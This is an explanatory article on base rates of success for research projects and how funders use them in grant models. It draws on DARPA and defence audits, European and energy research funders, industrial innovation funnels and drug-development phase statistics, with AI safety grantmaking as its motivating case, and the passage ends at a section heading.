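# Base rates of success for research projects and their use in grant models

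## What the probability of success does in a grant model

Many research funders weigh grants with a small quantitative model that compares the good a project would do with its cost. One input is the probability of success, which is the chance that the grant produces a stated result by a stated date. Where funders have a base rate, the share of past projects of some kind that succeeded, they use it to judge this probability. For new medicines and some social programmes, they can take the number from long records. For most speculative research, including research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), someone has to estimate it, often the applicant or a grantmaker who already likes the project.

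### The basic model

In its simplest form the model is one line:

expected value per dollar = (probability of success × value if successful) / cost

Expected value is the average result a funder would get by making the same bet many times. Suppose a team asks for $100,000 to build a tool for testing AI models. The funder values the tool at $1 million if outside laboratories use it and at nothing otherwise. If the probability of outside use is 60%, the grant has an expected value of $600,000, or $6 per dollar granted. At 15%, that falls to $150,000, or $1.50 per dollar. The result is proportional to the probability, so a funder who uses 60% when the right figure is 15% overstates the grant's expected value fourfold.

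That error can decide whether a grant meets the funder's requirement. If the funder requires $3 per dollar and the grant reaches that at a 30% probability of success, it passes at 60% and fails at 15%. An estimate of 60% can understate the grant's value by a factor of at most 1.7, since no probability exceeds 100%, but it overstates the value tenfold if the right number is 6% and a hundredfold if it is 0.6%. When probabilities are low, a difference of a few percentage points can be a large error, since using 5% instead of 1% overstates the value fivefold.

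Working models have more terms, but the probability enters them in the same way. *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025) describes the version that staff used at Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving. They multiplied the benefits per year by the years of benefits and the chance of success, then divided by the cost.

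Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Calculated Impact* (2009) adds a term for the share of the result that the funder can claim, and gives an example from the Hewlett Foundation, which was considering $30 million of grants against corruption in Nigeria. Its staff thought that the whole effort, including other funders' money, could double the incomes of 8 million poor people, worth $6,440 to each over ten years. They gave this a 25% probability and credited the foundation with 10% of the effect. The foundation's expected share was therefore 200,000 people, or about $43 of extra income per dollar granted. With a 10% probability, the return would be $17 per dollar. The 25% was based on conversations with outside experts and the foundation's experience of similar grants in Mexico, not on a count of comparable programmes.

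In two other cases in the article, the funder set the probability of success at 1. Robin Hood, a New York anti-poverty foundation, does this for an established job-training programme. This is correct because the foundation counts benefits only for the trainees who found work (in its illustration, 31 of 150 still had jobs after a year), so a further discount would count the same failures twice. Acumen Fund, which invests in businesses serving the poor, used 1 for simplicity when it compared a loan to a Tanzanian maker of bed nets with a grant to a charity that hands out nets. It found the loan about 24 times as cost-effective. But using 1 for both assumes that they are equally likely to succeed. If the factory were half as likely to succeed as the charity, the loan would be about 12 times as cost-effective.

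Some funders deliberately accept low probabilities of success. In 2016 Open Philanthropy described its approach as hits-based giving, in which a funder backs many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the failures. It was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail". Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates the idea with two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The two grants have the same expected value, but if the chance of success were 2.5% instead of 10%, the risky grant would prevent only 125 deaths on average.

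### Four success criteria

A probability of success means little until the funder specifies which event counts as success. Four events are commonly called success in research grants, and they differ greatly in difficulty. The table shows all four for the imagined testing tool, using invented numbers.

| Success criterion | Event for the imagined tool | Chance, given the row above | Chance from the outset |
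|---|---|---|---|
| The work was delivered | The team releases the tool and a report by the end of 2027 | 90% | 90% |
| It met its technical goals | The tool finds at least 80% of the faults planted in models new to the team | two in three | 60% |
| Someone else used it | Two outside laboratories or institutes use it in a published evaluation by the end of 2028 | one in four | 15% |
| It changed an outcome in the world | A developer repairs or holds back a model because of a fault the tool found, by the end of 2029 | one in five | 3% |

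The values in the last column fall with each row because the table counts each event only if the one above it also happened. In practice, a laboratory might adopt a tool that missed its technical targets. If laboratories adopted one in twenty of the tools that were delivered but missed their targets, the chance of use would rise from 15% to 16.5%.

The table includes both the 60% and the 15% from the earlier example. A funder can therefore make the fourfold error even if none of its estimates is optimistic, by multiplying the chance that the tool works by the value of laboratories using it. A funder can avoid this by using the probability and value of the same event. If a changed outcome is worth $5 million, a 3% chance of it is worth $150,000, the same as 15% of the $1 million for laboratory use, so the funder can use either row. But multiplying the 90% chance of delivery by the $5 million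 gives $4.5 million, which is thirty times too much.

The gaps between the rows of the invented case also occur in real projects. Coefficient Giving reports that many of its science projects complete their research without materially advancing the field. Lewars (2026), in *AI governance work needs much better monitoring*, recalls a grantee who reported 20 policy recommendations as a success and, when pressed, said that only 20% had been implemented even in part. Work can also be used without producing the intended outcome. The discussion beneath that post describes an organisation that had placed someone in government, who then wrote the memo on an AI safety decision that went to the National Security Council. The organisation reported this as an achievement about a week after the administration had ignored the memo and done the opposite.

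Use is often the practical compromise for donors who want a success criterion they can check. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) applies this criterion to 18 AI safety proposals, on the grounds that delivery reveals too little and impact is too hard to measure. One proposal, which resembles the imagined tool, came from Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models and was seeking $1.96 million. The forecast question was whether two frontier laboratories or government institutes would document the use of its tools in official evaluations by the end of 2028. An automated forecaster estimated the probability at 31% if the donor met the whole request and 21% if the donor gave nothing, in which case other donors might still fund the work. These estimates are weak evidence about Transluce because an AI system produced them from web research, the post's author works for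 the company that sells the system, and the deadline is more than two years away.

The comparison is still useful because it shows a second way to use the wrong probability. The donor's money raises the probability of success by 10 percentage points, so a donor who enters 31% claims credit for successes that would have happened anyway. Other models correct for this in a separate term. Hewlett's staff used the 10% share of credit, and Hickman describes a default assumption that a grant brings a benefit forward by five years. A modeller should apply exactly one such correction for the same effect.

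### Why AI safety grants have few data of their own

For several reasons, there is largely no record of how earlier AI safety grants scored on any of the four criteria. Such a record would be the obvious source for the probability.

The goals of AI alignment research are new. A drug developer starting a first-stage (Phase 1) trial can look back on many earlier trials that addressed much the same question. A team that wants to detect deception in a language model is working on a kind of system that hardly existed ten years ago, and it has no settled test of success. The funding is recent too. The Alignment Project, an international programme led by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), opened in July 2025 and has only now named its first 60 grantees, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026).

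Results are also slow to arrive and hard to attribute. Lewars, who advises large donors, writes that policy work can seldom be tested in randomised trials, that its effects can take years, and that several groups usually push on the same issue at once. In AI governance, people also disagree about which regulations would be good, so two observers could score the passage of the same law differently. He cites a finding by the think tank Future Matters that 13 of 22 major donors could not tell whether AI governance work achieves anything.

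Few funders commission follow-up studies of small grants, also because the studies cost too much relative to the grants. According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund, a long-standing source of small AI safety grants that is now closing, has made more than 820 grants since 2017 for a total of just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. A $10,000 follow-up study would cost nearly a quarter of that average. Recording forecasts of grant outcomes would cost less, but in a forum exchange titled *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, one of the managers answered that they had not historically done so and suggested starting with some of the larger grants.

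Lewars thinks donors exaggerate the difficulty of collecting such data. He grants that measuring the impact of policy work is hard, but says it is routine to write down a few targets beforehand, have the grantee put a probability on each, and score them once a year. A climate advocacy group did this with his firm in 2025, giving itself a 25% chance of protecting one energy loan subsidy and a 60% chance of keeping certain tax credits. Lewars has a commercial interest in monitoring, but the example supports his view that data are missing partly because nobody has collected them, though collecting them now would help future funders more than present ones.

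### Borrowing a probability from other projects

A funder without a record of its own can use the record of others. A reference class is a set of past projects similar enough to the new one that their results help estimate its chance of success. The base rate is the share of those projects that met the chosen success criterion. The criterion is part of the definition because the same hundred projects may have a base rate of 90% for delivery and 15% for outside use.

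The base rate usually provides the prior, which is the probability of success assigned to a project before considering its details. A prior can also be a range of probabilities, such as 5% to 30%, most likely near 15%. In Hickman's example, staff assessing a Phase 1 drug trial start from a 50% chance that it advances to Phase 2, then move up or down according to how the trial compares with the average.

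Chloe Cockburn, in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, shows how ignoring the prior leads to error. Someone who hears that an American is an avid reader, and has to guess whether that person is a farmer or a librarian, might be 70% sure of librarian. But the United States has about 12 farmers for every librarian. Even if avid reading is twice as common among librarians, there are still six avid readers who farm for every one who is a librarian, so the chance of librarian is one in seven. The attractive details of a grant proposal correspond to the reading habit in this example.

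Forecasters call an estimate based on a project's own plan and details the inside view, and one based on the record of similar projects the outside view. Cockburn, who directed criminal justice grants at Open Philanthropy, gives an example that relies almost entirely on the inside view. A funder gives a campaign to close a jail a 20% chance of success. It puts the chance that the mayor will call for closure at 25%, and the chance of closure if she does at 50%. (These numbers imply a 10% chance of closure if she doesn't.) The mayor then promises the organisers that she will make the announcement. If she usually keeps such promises, the funder may raise the chance that she calls for closure to 90%, which raises the chance of closure to 46%. These steps are sensible, but the initial 20% was based on what the campaign itself had said. An outside view would start with the share of funded jail-closure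 campaigns that had succeeded.

Forecasts can be judged afterwards on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that about 70% of the things given a 70% chance happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the projects that succeed than to those that fail. Suppose 15 of 100 projects succeed. A forecaster who gives each project 15% is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so the forecasts don't help in choosing among the projects. Another forecaster gives 80% to the 15 that succeed and 60% to the other 85. This ranks them perfectly, but the average forecast is 63%, so a model using these forecasts overstates the number of successes about fourfold. A base rate mainly helps with calibration, which funders have reason to worry about, since Coefficient Giving suspects that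 its own models are more often optimistic than pessimistic.

### The "success rate" of applications

Public funders publish "success rates" that look like base rates for research but measure how often applications are funded. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2023) defines its rate as the percentage of reviewed grant applications that receive funding. *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (NIH, 2026) reports a rate of 13.0% for research project grants, with 8,161 awards on 62,592 applications. Two years earlier, the rate was 21.3%. It dropped because applications rose and awards fell, not because research became less likely to work. NIH thinks awards fell partly because it paid for more of its grants up front.

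The Alignment Project funded about 7% of applications, making 60 grants from more than 800 applications. This rate reflects how competitive the funding was, not how likely the 60 funded projects are to succeed. An applicant deciding whether to spend a month on a proposal needs to consider both probabilities. If there is a 7% chance of funding and a 15% chance that outsiders then use the result, the chance of both is about 1%. A funder deciding whether to approve the grant should include only the 15% in its model.

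## Audits of DARPA and other public research funders

Some government agencies deliberately fund speculative research, and several reviewers have tried to count how often it succeeds. The best known of these agencies is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US government founded in 1958. Its funding contributed to stealth aircraft, precision-guided missiles and the internet. DARPA does not equip the armed forces itself, so reviewers usually judge it by transition, which happens when a technology passes from the agency to a user or to a programme that will field it. Of the four success criteria in the table above, transition is closest to use by someone else.

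### The programmes that DARPA began in 1991

The most useful count is in *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson 2001), which describes how a team at the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies followed the programmes that DARPA started in fiscal 1991. The team included all of that year's programmes to avoid favouring successes or failures. It chose 1991 because DARPA's technologies had typically taken five to twenty years to reach a fielded system. By 2001, many of the programmes had finished, and their records were still more or less available.

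The team compiled a list of 18 programmes from budget data, directors' statements and calls for proposals. It deliberately left out one, a counter-drugs programme that moved to the Justice Department within two years, and admitted that it might have missed others. It then interviewed the programme managers and, where it could, the contractors and military officials who had worked with them.

By this count, 12 of the 18 programmes (67%) had transitioned a product. A product qualified if it had entered a fielded military system or a major system still under development, and DARPA had played a substantial part in starting, advancing or applying it. Six of the twelve programmes passed their products directly to a military purchasing organisation, four went through a company that invested its own money, and two went through a military or defence department laboratory. One of the remaining six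 programmes, on radio-frequency vacuum electronics, was still under development, so the rate could have risen later.

The result surprised the team, which had expected about 25% from earlier figures on DARPA. The team also compared it with an industry study of new products, which suggested 18% to 25% for projects at a similar stage. The institute had also studied DARPA's Technology Reinvestment Project and in 1996 projected a transition rate of 33% for it. This is a forecast, so it is weaker evidence than a count of finished programmes.

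Richardson gives several reasons to doubt that 67% is typical. Nine of the 18 programmes were of kinds that probably transition more easily. Five were insertion programmes, which DARPA designed to get a technology into military equipment faster, and four were consortia, in which companies, universities and government shared ideas and costs. Seven of these nine transitioned (78%), against five of the other nine (56%). The difference of two programmes could easily be chance, but it is also plausible, because transition is the main goal of an insertion programme, and companies that pay part of a consortium's costs may steer it away from risky work.

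The team's product ratings also suggest that the 1991 programmes were less risky than usual, if riskier programmes tend to produce more important products. The team scored each transitioned product from 1 to 3 for its importance to the military. The 1991 products averaged 1.33, compared with 1.52 for all the transitions it had found from the 1990s and 1.7 for those from DARPA's whole history.

The measured success rate also depends on how thoroughly transitions are searched for. Before the interviews, the team had used documents to compile a list of DARPA's transitions in the 1990s, but the list contained only half of those the team later found among the 1991 programmes. Based on the list alone, the same 18 programmes would have had six transitions, a rate of 33%. Richardson attributes such gaps to rapid turnover of programme managers, weak record-keeping and companies that don't mention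 DARPA's role when they sell the result. He also suspects that the agency has a reason not to count transitions, because Congress has misread such numbers in the past.

So a low published rate may partly reflect poor records. But a search through interviews can overstate success, because it relies on people with an interest in the answer. For example, the claim that two of the consortia had revolutionised optical networking came from the DARPA manager responsible for them. DARPA also paid for the study, and one of its programme managers contributed ideas and information. The authors describe their conclusions as their own and published the weaknesses of the 67% figure, but nobody outside the project checked the count.

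Even with perfect records, 18 programmes would be too few to estimate DARPA's success rate precisely. If they were a random sample of DARPA's work, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples) would run from roughly 44% to 84%. The real uncertainty is larger because the programmes were not chosen at random.

The rate also depends heavily on the success criterion. The lowest importance score, 1, meant only that the product had transitioned. A score of 2 meant widespread or important use, and a 3 meant that the product dramatically changed how a military service operates. The table applies each criterion to the same programmes.

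| Success criterion | 1991 programmes that met it | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A transition that already appeared on the team's earlier list | 6 of 18 | 33% |
| Any transition that the team found | 12 of 18 | 67% |
| Any transition, leaving out insertion programmes and consortia | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| Widespread or important military use | 4 of 18 | 22% |
| A dramatic change in how a service operates | 0 of 18 | 0% |

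A funder estimating the chance that anyone will use a project's result could start from the 56% or the 67%. If the model values a success on the assumption that its use will be widespread or important, the right figure from this group is 22%, and using 67% would overstate the expected value threefold.

The zero in the last row is less informative. Over DARPA's first forty years, the team gave the top score to six of about 125 known transitions, including the internet, stealth and large phased-array radars. That is about 5% of transitions, or about 3% of programmes if two-thirds of programmes transition. At that rate, a group of 18 programmes would contain no such product more often than not. The true share is probably lower, because the transitions missing from the list are more likely to be obscure than famous. But products can take decades to show their importance. The internet grew out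 of a network of four computers in 1969, and Richardson names several technologies from the 1990s, including microscopic machines and very small satellites, that might still have earned the top score after 2001.

These few products may matter more than the transition rate. Richardson observes that a year with a single transition would look poor unless the product was something like the internet. Hits-based giving relies on the same reasoning, which implies that a transition rate alone cannot show whether DARPA's budget was well spent.

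Of the study's six programmes that had not transitioned, five were in basic or applied research, where technical uncertainty is greatest. Three had no clear objective, no written plan for transition and little support from the armed forces. These features would be useful in a forecast because a funder can observe them at the start. But to know how far they should lower the forecast, the funder also needs to know how many of the twelve successes shared them at the start. The team knew each programme's outcome when it judged whether the objective had been clear, so the pattern may look stronger than it would have in 1991.

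Some results had little to do with the quality of the research. An insertion programme on diamond materials achieved its technical aims but failed to transition. DARPA ended another programme, SPEAKeasy, two and a half years early, with no sponsor to continue it. The programme's manager found a place for it only through a chance opportunity.

### Why GAO could not state a rate for DARPA

In 2015 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency*, a review of 150 programmes that DARPA had completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. The auditors concluded that DARPA had some success with transition, but they could not reliably state how often it occurred. DARPA defined and assessed transitions inconsistently, in part because it did not track them well. Richardson had recommended a better tracking system in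 2001.

The Department of Defense had no standard definition either, so each agency could decide what counted as a transition. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), a press account of the audit, describes a project on biofouling, the growth of algae and barnacles on ships, that DARPA counted as a transition and GAO did not. One disputed project would change a rate based on 150 programmes by less than a percentage point, but if one programme in five were disputed in the same way, the choice of definition would change the rate by 20 points.

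Even with a consistent definition, the result would not have been a reliable base rate, because the audit covered only the 150 programmes that DARPA had completed successfully and left out those it had abandoned. Suppose that 90 of the 150 had transitioned and that DARPA had abandoned another 50. The rate would be 60% of completed programmes but only 45% of those that DARPA began. A grantmaker deciding whether to fund a project needs the second figure, because the project may never be completed. The Potomac team's smaller count avoids this problem because the team followed programmes from their start.

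GAO examined a random sample of ten programmes more closely to learn why technologies transitioned. It was not trying to estimate a transition rate, and ten programmes would have been too few to do so reliably. If five had transitioned, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

The sample is more useful for adjusting a forecast. The auditors identified four factors behind successful transitions. The two they thought most important were military or commercial demand for the planned technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible when a programme began. The other two appeared only once the work was under way, so a funder can use them to decide whether to renew a grant but not whether to make it.

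The Department of Defense disputed several of the audit's findings. According to Nextgov, its official Stephen Welby wrote that they gave an inaccurate picture of DARPA's processes. The department later pointed out that a DARPA office already recorded the final transition status of programmes. The department declined to order more reviews of transition plans, more training for managers or wider publication of technical data, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented. DARPA may have had a defensible reason, since it treats transition as secondary to creating radically new technology.

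Nobody seems to have published a count that supports the often-repeated claim that most DARPA programmes fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress, refers to the agency's culture of risk-taking and tolerance for failure, but this does not show how often programmes fail. The Potomac team had expected a success rate of 25%, so a low estimate was already in circulation by 2001, but the team's own count contradicted it. The claim can still be true under a demanding criterion, since 14 of the 18 programmes from 1991 failed if success means widespread or important military use.

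### Technical success and use in the Rapid Innovation Program

Another defence programme, the Rapid Innovation Program (or Rapid Innovation Fund), has separate figures for technical success and use. Congress created it to move promising technologies into military equipment. It normally limited each project to $3 million and two years, and about nine in ten awards went to small businesses. Its projects ranged from software for training officers to a hand pump that purifies water on the battlefield.

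GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015) reports on the 175 projects funded with fiscal 2011 money. In an October 2014 review, the Department of Defense judged that 85% of them were likely to meet at least 80% of their main technical goals. Eighty-eight of the projects (50%) had a commitment of future funding from a military user or another partner, which the department treats as a sign that transition is likely. For projects funded with fiscal 2012 money, the figures were 78% and 41%. In both years, the share of projects with a funding commitment was 35 to 37 percentage points lower than the share likely to meet the technical criterion.

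Both figures were forecasts that the department had collected from its own project officials, who worked with the contractors and may have tended to be optimistic. GAO therefore examined what had happened to the 52 projects due to finish by July 2014. It interviewed officials, reviewed project documents and found that 44 had finished. The table shows the outcomes of those 44.

| Outcome | Army | Air Force | Navy | Other defence bodies | All |
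|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitioned | 3 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 22 |
| Technology worked, but no user had committed to it | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Needed more development or testing | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Missed requirements or did not beat existing technology | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Total completed | 10 | 8 | 17 | 9 | 44 |

Of the 44 completed projects, 22 (50%) had transitioned. In 12 of the other 22, the technology had worked but no user had committed to it. The technology therefore either transitioned or worked in a demonstration in 34 of the 44 projects (77%), and 22 of those 34 (65%) transitioned. A model with separate terms for technical success and use would multiply these two rates and get the same 50%.

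Some projects went unused for reasons that the research team could hardly control. One Navy project produced a filter against interference in military radios and found an interested partner, but the partner could not get money for it in the 2015 or 2016 budget. Other projects lost their users when priorities changed, for instance as missions in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. Some projects also fell short technically. An antenna meant to work despite jamming missed a performance standard, and a new flare was not much better than the one the Air Force already had.

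A few of the projects that did not transition were never meant to. For example, the Army built a prototype field kitchen to help write the requirements for a programme planned for 2019, and officials considered the information useful. Counting such a project as a failure is correct if the grant model defines success as use in the field, but it understates how often teams achieved their goals.

The rate also depends on the cutoff date. Eight of the 52 projects due by July 2014 had not finished by then, so only 42% of the 52 had both finished and transitioned. The rate would probably be higher with a later cutoff, since officials thought a transition could come two years or more after a project ended. A funder who uses the 50% rate is therefore estimating the chance that a completed project transitions soon after it ends.

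Transition rates also differed among the armed services. The Air Force and Navy together transitioned 15 of 25 completed projects (60%), while the Army transitioned 3 of 10 (30%). The Air Force and Navy had largely asked the offices that buy equipment what they needed, whereas the Army had at first relied on its scientists to choose topics. GAO thought that early commitment from users and mature technology both helped, but noted that the department had not studied how much these factors explained the differences. Ten Army projects are too few to be conclusive, but the result is consistent with the auditors' finding that demand at the outset was one of the two most important factors at DARPA.

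These rates also come from a highly selected group. For fiscal 2011, companies submitted 3,626 short papers, from which the department invited 268 full proposals and funded 175 projects. Of the funded projects outside the Army, 74% went to companies that had received federal small-business research funding for earlier work. A funder that supports a larger share of its applicants, or supports them at an earlier stage, should expect a lower transition rate unless its applicants are unusually good.

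GAO recommended that the department set a goal for the share of projects that should transition. The department refused, arguing that a goal would discourage innovative projects and that too few had finished for a fair assessment. GAO later reported that the department had published a report on the programme's transition performance in July 2020 but still had no goal. By then, the programme had received no money for fiscal 2020.

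### Higher rates for more mature technology

The Rapid Innovation Program's 50% rate was low compared with similar schemes. In a 2013 review of defence programmes that help technologies reach military users, GAO found self-reported transition rates of about 55% to 85%, with an average of over 70%. Most of the programmes did not track technologies after transition, so they could seldom tell whether the technologies had brought any benefit.

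Much of the high average comes from how the programmes selected projects. Most took technology that was already fairly mature, and they usually checked first that a user wanted it and that its cost and schedule fitted the programme's criteria. The defence department rates maturity with technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (complete system proven in real operations). A prototype tested in a relevant environment is at level 6. The Rapid Innovation projects that GAO reviewed started at levels from 2 to 8, with about half below 6. Their lower transition rate is what one would expect if maturity helps.

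The 67% figure for the DARPA programmes from 1991 is close to the average for technology that was nearly ready, which is surprising because DARPA's task is to take on harder problems. This may be partly because DARPA continued its programmes for longer. Eleven of the twelve successful products had reached level 6 or higher by the time they left the agency. The mix of programmes in 1991 and a generous definition of transition may also have contributed. None of these explanations supports applying 67% to a new and unproven idea with a small budget and two years to show results.

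The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which is modelled on DARPA and funds research for the US intelligence agencies, has reported that about 70% of its completed research transitions to government users. A former director considered this too high for an agency that is supposed to take risks. IARPA made the count itself and included only completed research, two weaknesses also seen in the defence audits. Including work that the agency stopped early would lower the figure, and a stricter definition of use could lower it further.

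### Civilian funders

Funders of basic science cannot use transition in the same way, because most of their projects have no intended user. The European Research Council, which funds individual scientists to pursue their own ideas, asks independent experts to grade a sample of its completed projects. In the first evaluation, published in 2016, the experts judged that 71% of the projects had produced a scientific breakthrough or major advance and about a quarter had made an incremental contribution.

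This 71% is not directly comparable to DARPA's 67% or IARPA's 70%. The experts graded projects on what they had added to knowledge, so a project could earn a high grade even if nobody used its results outside science. The rate also depends on where the experts drew the line between a major advance and an incremental one. Breakthroughs alone were about a fifth of the projects, so a grant model that counts only breakthroughs as successes should start from a rate much lower than 71%. The sample consisted of completed projects by scientists who had already won a very competitive grant, which limits how far the result applies to less established applicants.

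The Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E) applies DARPA's approach to energy technology and made its first grants in 2009. *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), by a National Academies committee, found that about half of the agency's projects had led to a peer-reviewed publication, about a quarter of the teams or technologies had attracted further funding, and about 13% of projects had resulted in a patent. Publication is close to a measure of delivery, while further funding at least shows that another party found the work worth paying for. These figures count recorded events, so they depend less on opinion than the European grades do. But new energy technologies can take decades to reach the market, and in 2017 it was too early for the committee to count how many had succeeded there.

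None of these rates shows how many projects would have succeeded without the agency's money. Goldstein, Doblinger, Baker and colleagues addressed this question in a 2020 *Nature Energy* article by comparing 25 clean-energy start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants, start-ups funded by a related government programme and other similar companies. The ARPA-E companies obtained more patents than every comparison group. They also had better business outcomes (survival, venture capital, and sale or stock-market listing) than the rejected applicants, but not significantly better than other clean-energy start-ups.

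The study included only 25 funded companies, so it could have missed a moderate business advantage. The gap between funded and rejected applicants is also hard to interpret, because ARPA-E presumably chose the applicants it thought were stronger. The patent result is the best evidence here that the grants made a difference, because it holds against every comparison group. A funder who judged the same grants by the companies' commercial success would have much less reason to claim credit, even if most of the companies survived.

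## Success rates by stage in industrial research and drug development

Public agencies mostly publish success rates for projects that passed a tough selection, and sometimes only for those that finished. Companies can start counting earlier, because they spend money on ideas long before they have a product to sell. The success rate depends heavily on which projects are in the denominator. In one set of industrial figures, it is 0.03% or 59% depending on the stage at which counting starts, with the same definition of success.

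### From raw ideas to commercial products

Those figures come from Stevens and Burley (1997), who concluded in *3,000 Raw Ideas = 1 Commercial Success* that most industries need about 3,000 raw ideas for each substantially new product that succeeds commercially. They generally called a product new only if it involved a significant change, such as one believed to be patentable. The table shows the odds at each stage, mostly from a University at Buffalo summary of the article. A submitted idea is one that has led to some minimal action. Disruptor League's *Away With the Innovation Funnel Process* (2015) gives simple experiments, patent filings and discussions with management as examples. The last column is calculated from the others by division.

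| Starting point | Number needed for one commercial success | Chance of commercial success | Chance of passing to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw idea | 3,000 | 0.03% | 10% |
| Submitted idea | 300 | 0.3% | 42% |
| Small project | 125 | 0.8% | 7% |
| Significant development | 9 | 11% | 44% |
| Major development | 4 | 25% | 43% |
| Commercial launch | 1.7 | 59% | 59% (succeeds) |

A funder who applies the 59% success rate for launched products to a small project overstates its chance of success more than seventyfold. Even the 11% rate in the next row would be about fourteen times too high, because only 9 of 125 small projects become significant developments. Managers presumably stop some of the other 116 to save money for better ones, so the low rate reflects their budgets as well as the quality of the ideas. A project with a grant that runs to its end regardless of results wouldn't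 be stopped for this reason.

The curve combines evidence on patents, projects in large companies, venture capital and independent inventors. Some of the inputs are rough, including those in the patent calculation. Stevens and Burley assumed at least ten raw ideas for every one submitted to a patent department. Of 100 submissions, about 37.5 became patents. Directors of invention management estimated that 5% to 10% of patented inventions had at least marginal commercial use. The calculation used 8%, which gives 3 such inventions per 100 submissions, or 9 per 300. Its final figure of one substantial success per 300 submissions therefore implies that only about one in nine of these inventions was more than marginal.

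A separate estimate for American industry put the success rate at 0.04% of raw ideas, close to the 0.03% from patents. But the figure of 3,000 raw ideas per success depends heavily on the rule of thumb that there are ten raw ideas per submission. With twenty, it would be 6,000. The later rows are probably more reliable, since companies are more likely to keep records of large developments and launches than of raw ideas. The Buffalo summary also reports that the curve had hardly changed in 40 years, though a curve built from such estimates could easily fail to show a moderate change.

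The curve can help funders avoid mistaking progress for failure. If a laboratory doubled the success rate of its small projects from 0.8% to 1.6%, more than 98% of them would still fail.

### Projects that work but do not pay

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data on industrial research in the 1960s and 1970s. Mansfield (1996), in *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations*, expressed a project's chance of economic success as a product of three probabilities:

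chance of economic success = chance of technical success × chance of commercialisation, given technical success × chance of economic success, given commercialisation

One drug laboratory in his data met the technical objectives in 76% of 79 projects. In the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, companies discontinued 624 of 1,878 second-phase projects before technical completion, so at most 67% succeeded technically.

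Many projects that succeeded technically did not succeed economically. Executives at 18 companies estimated that the share of projects succeeding economically would have risen by about half if marketing and production staff had exploited the results properly. Executives outside research seemed to agree with those inside it. This estimate limits the last two probabilities combined. If economic successes could rise by half with no more technical successes, at most two-thirds of the technically successful projects were already succeeding economically. In a company that completed 76% of its projects, that would limit economic successes to about 51% of all projects.

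In data from 20 chemical, drug, petroleum and electronics companies, all three probabilities were higher where the company evaluated a project's economic potential sooner. Commercialisation was also more likely where research and marketing worked closely together. Well-run companies may both evaluate projects early and succeed more often, so the correlation doesn't prove that early evaluation caused the successes. It is consistent with the defence audits, in which early demand from users was associated with transition.

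The 79 drug projects also show that forecasts can be accurate on average but poor for individual projects. At the proposal stage, staff gave these projects an average 81% chance of technical completion, close to the 76% that succeeded. But they overstated the risk of small technical advances and understated the risk of medium and large ones. Their forecasts also did little to distinguish successes from failures. Mansfield reports that even when used in the best way, the forecasts gave wrong predictions for about 30% of projects, compared with 36% by chance. Predicting success for every project would have been wrong for only 24%.

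The 76% figure also has no time limit. At the same company, drug projects took on average almost three times as long as planned and cost about twice as much. A model that counts a project as successful only if it finishes by the date in its proposal should therefore use a lower probability, perhaps much lower.

Estimates of the value of success were no better. A year after finishing development of 57 new products and processes, one large company forecast their profits. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of at least two for 62% of the products and half of the processes. The company tended to overestimate small profits and underestimate large ones. Five years after development, its forecasts were still that inaccurate for 15% of the products and 6% of the processes. Mansfield acknowledged that all these data were old, but the few research executives he interviewed in the 1990s thought forecasting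 had not improved much, and many thought it had become worse.

### Drug development phase by phase

Success rates are better documented in drug development than in any other kind of research, because regulators require companies to test each drug in a fixed series of phases. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety in a small number of people, Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 trials test it in larger groups. The company then asks a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for approval.

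Researchers at the consultancy McKinsey estimated the chance of passing each step of drug development in 2012–2014. They separated small molecules, which are usually made by chemical synthesis, from biologics, which come from living cells.

| Step | Small molecules | Biologics |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to Phase 2 | 49% | 64% |
| Phase 2 to Phase 3 | 32% | 43% |
| Phase 3 to application for approval | 62% | 72% |
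| Application to approval | 94% | 94% |
| Approval to launch | 100% | 98% |
| All steps multiplied | 9% | 18% |

The 49% is close to the 50% that grantmakers start from in Hickman's example of a Phase 1 trial, but success in that trial only moves the drug to Phase 2. A small molecule has a 9% chance of reaching the market when it enters Phase 1, 19% when it enters Phase 2 and 58% when it enters Phase 3. A model that values the grant by the number of patients a marketed drug would treat should therefore use 9% rather than 50%.

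Biologics succeeded more often, by a factor of about 1.3 in each of the first two phases and 1.2 in the third, and these small advantages multiplied to double the overall success rate.

### Why studies of the same industry disagree

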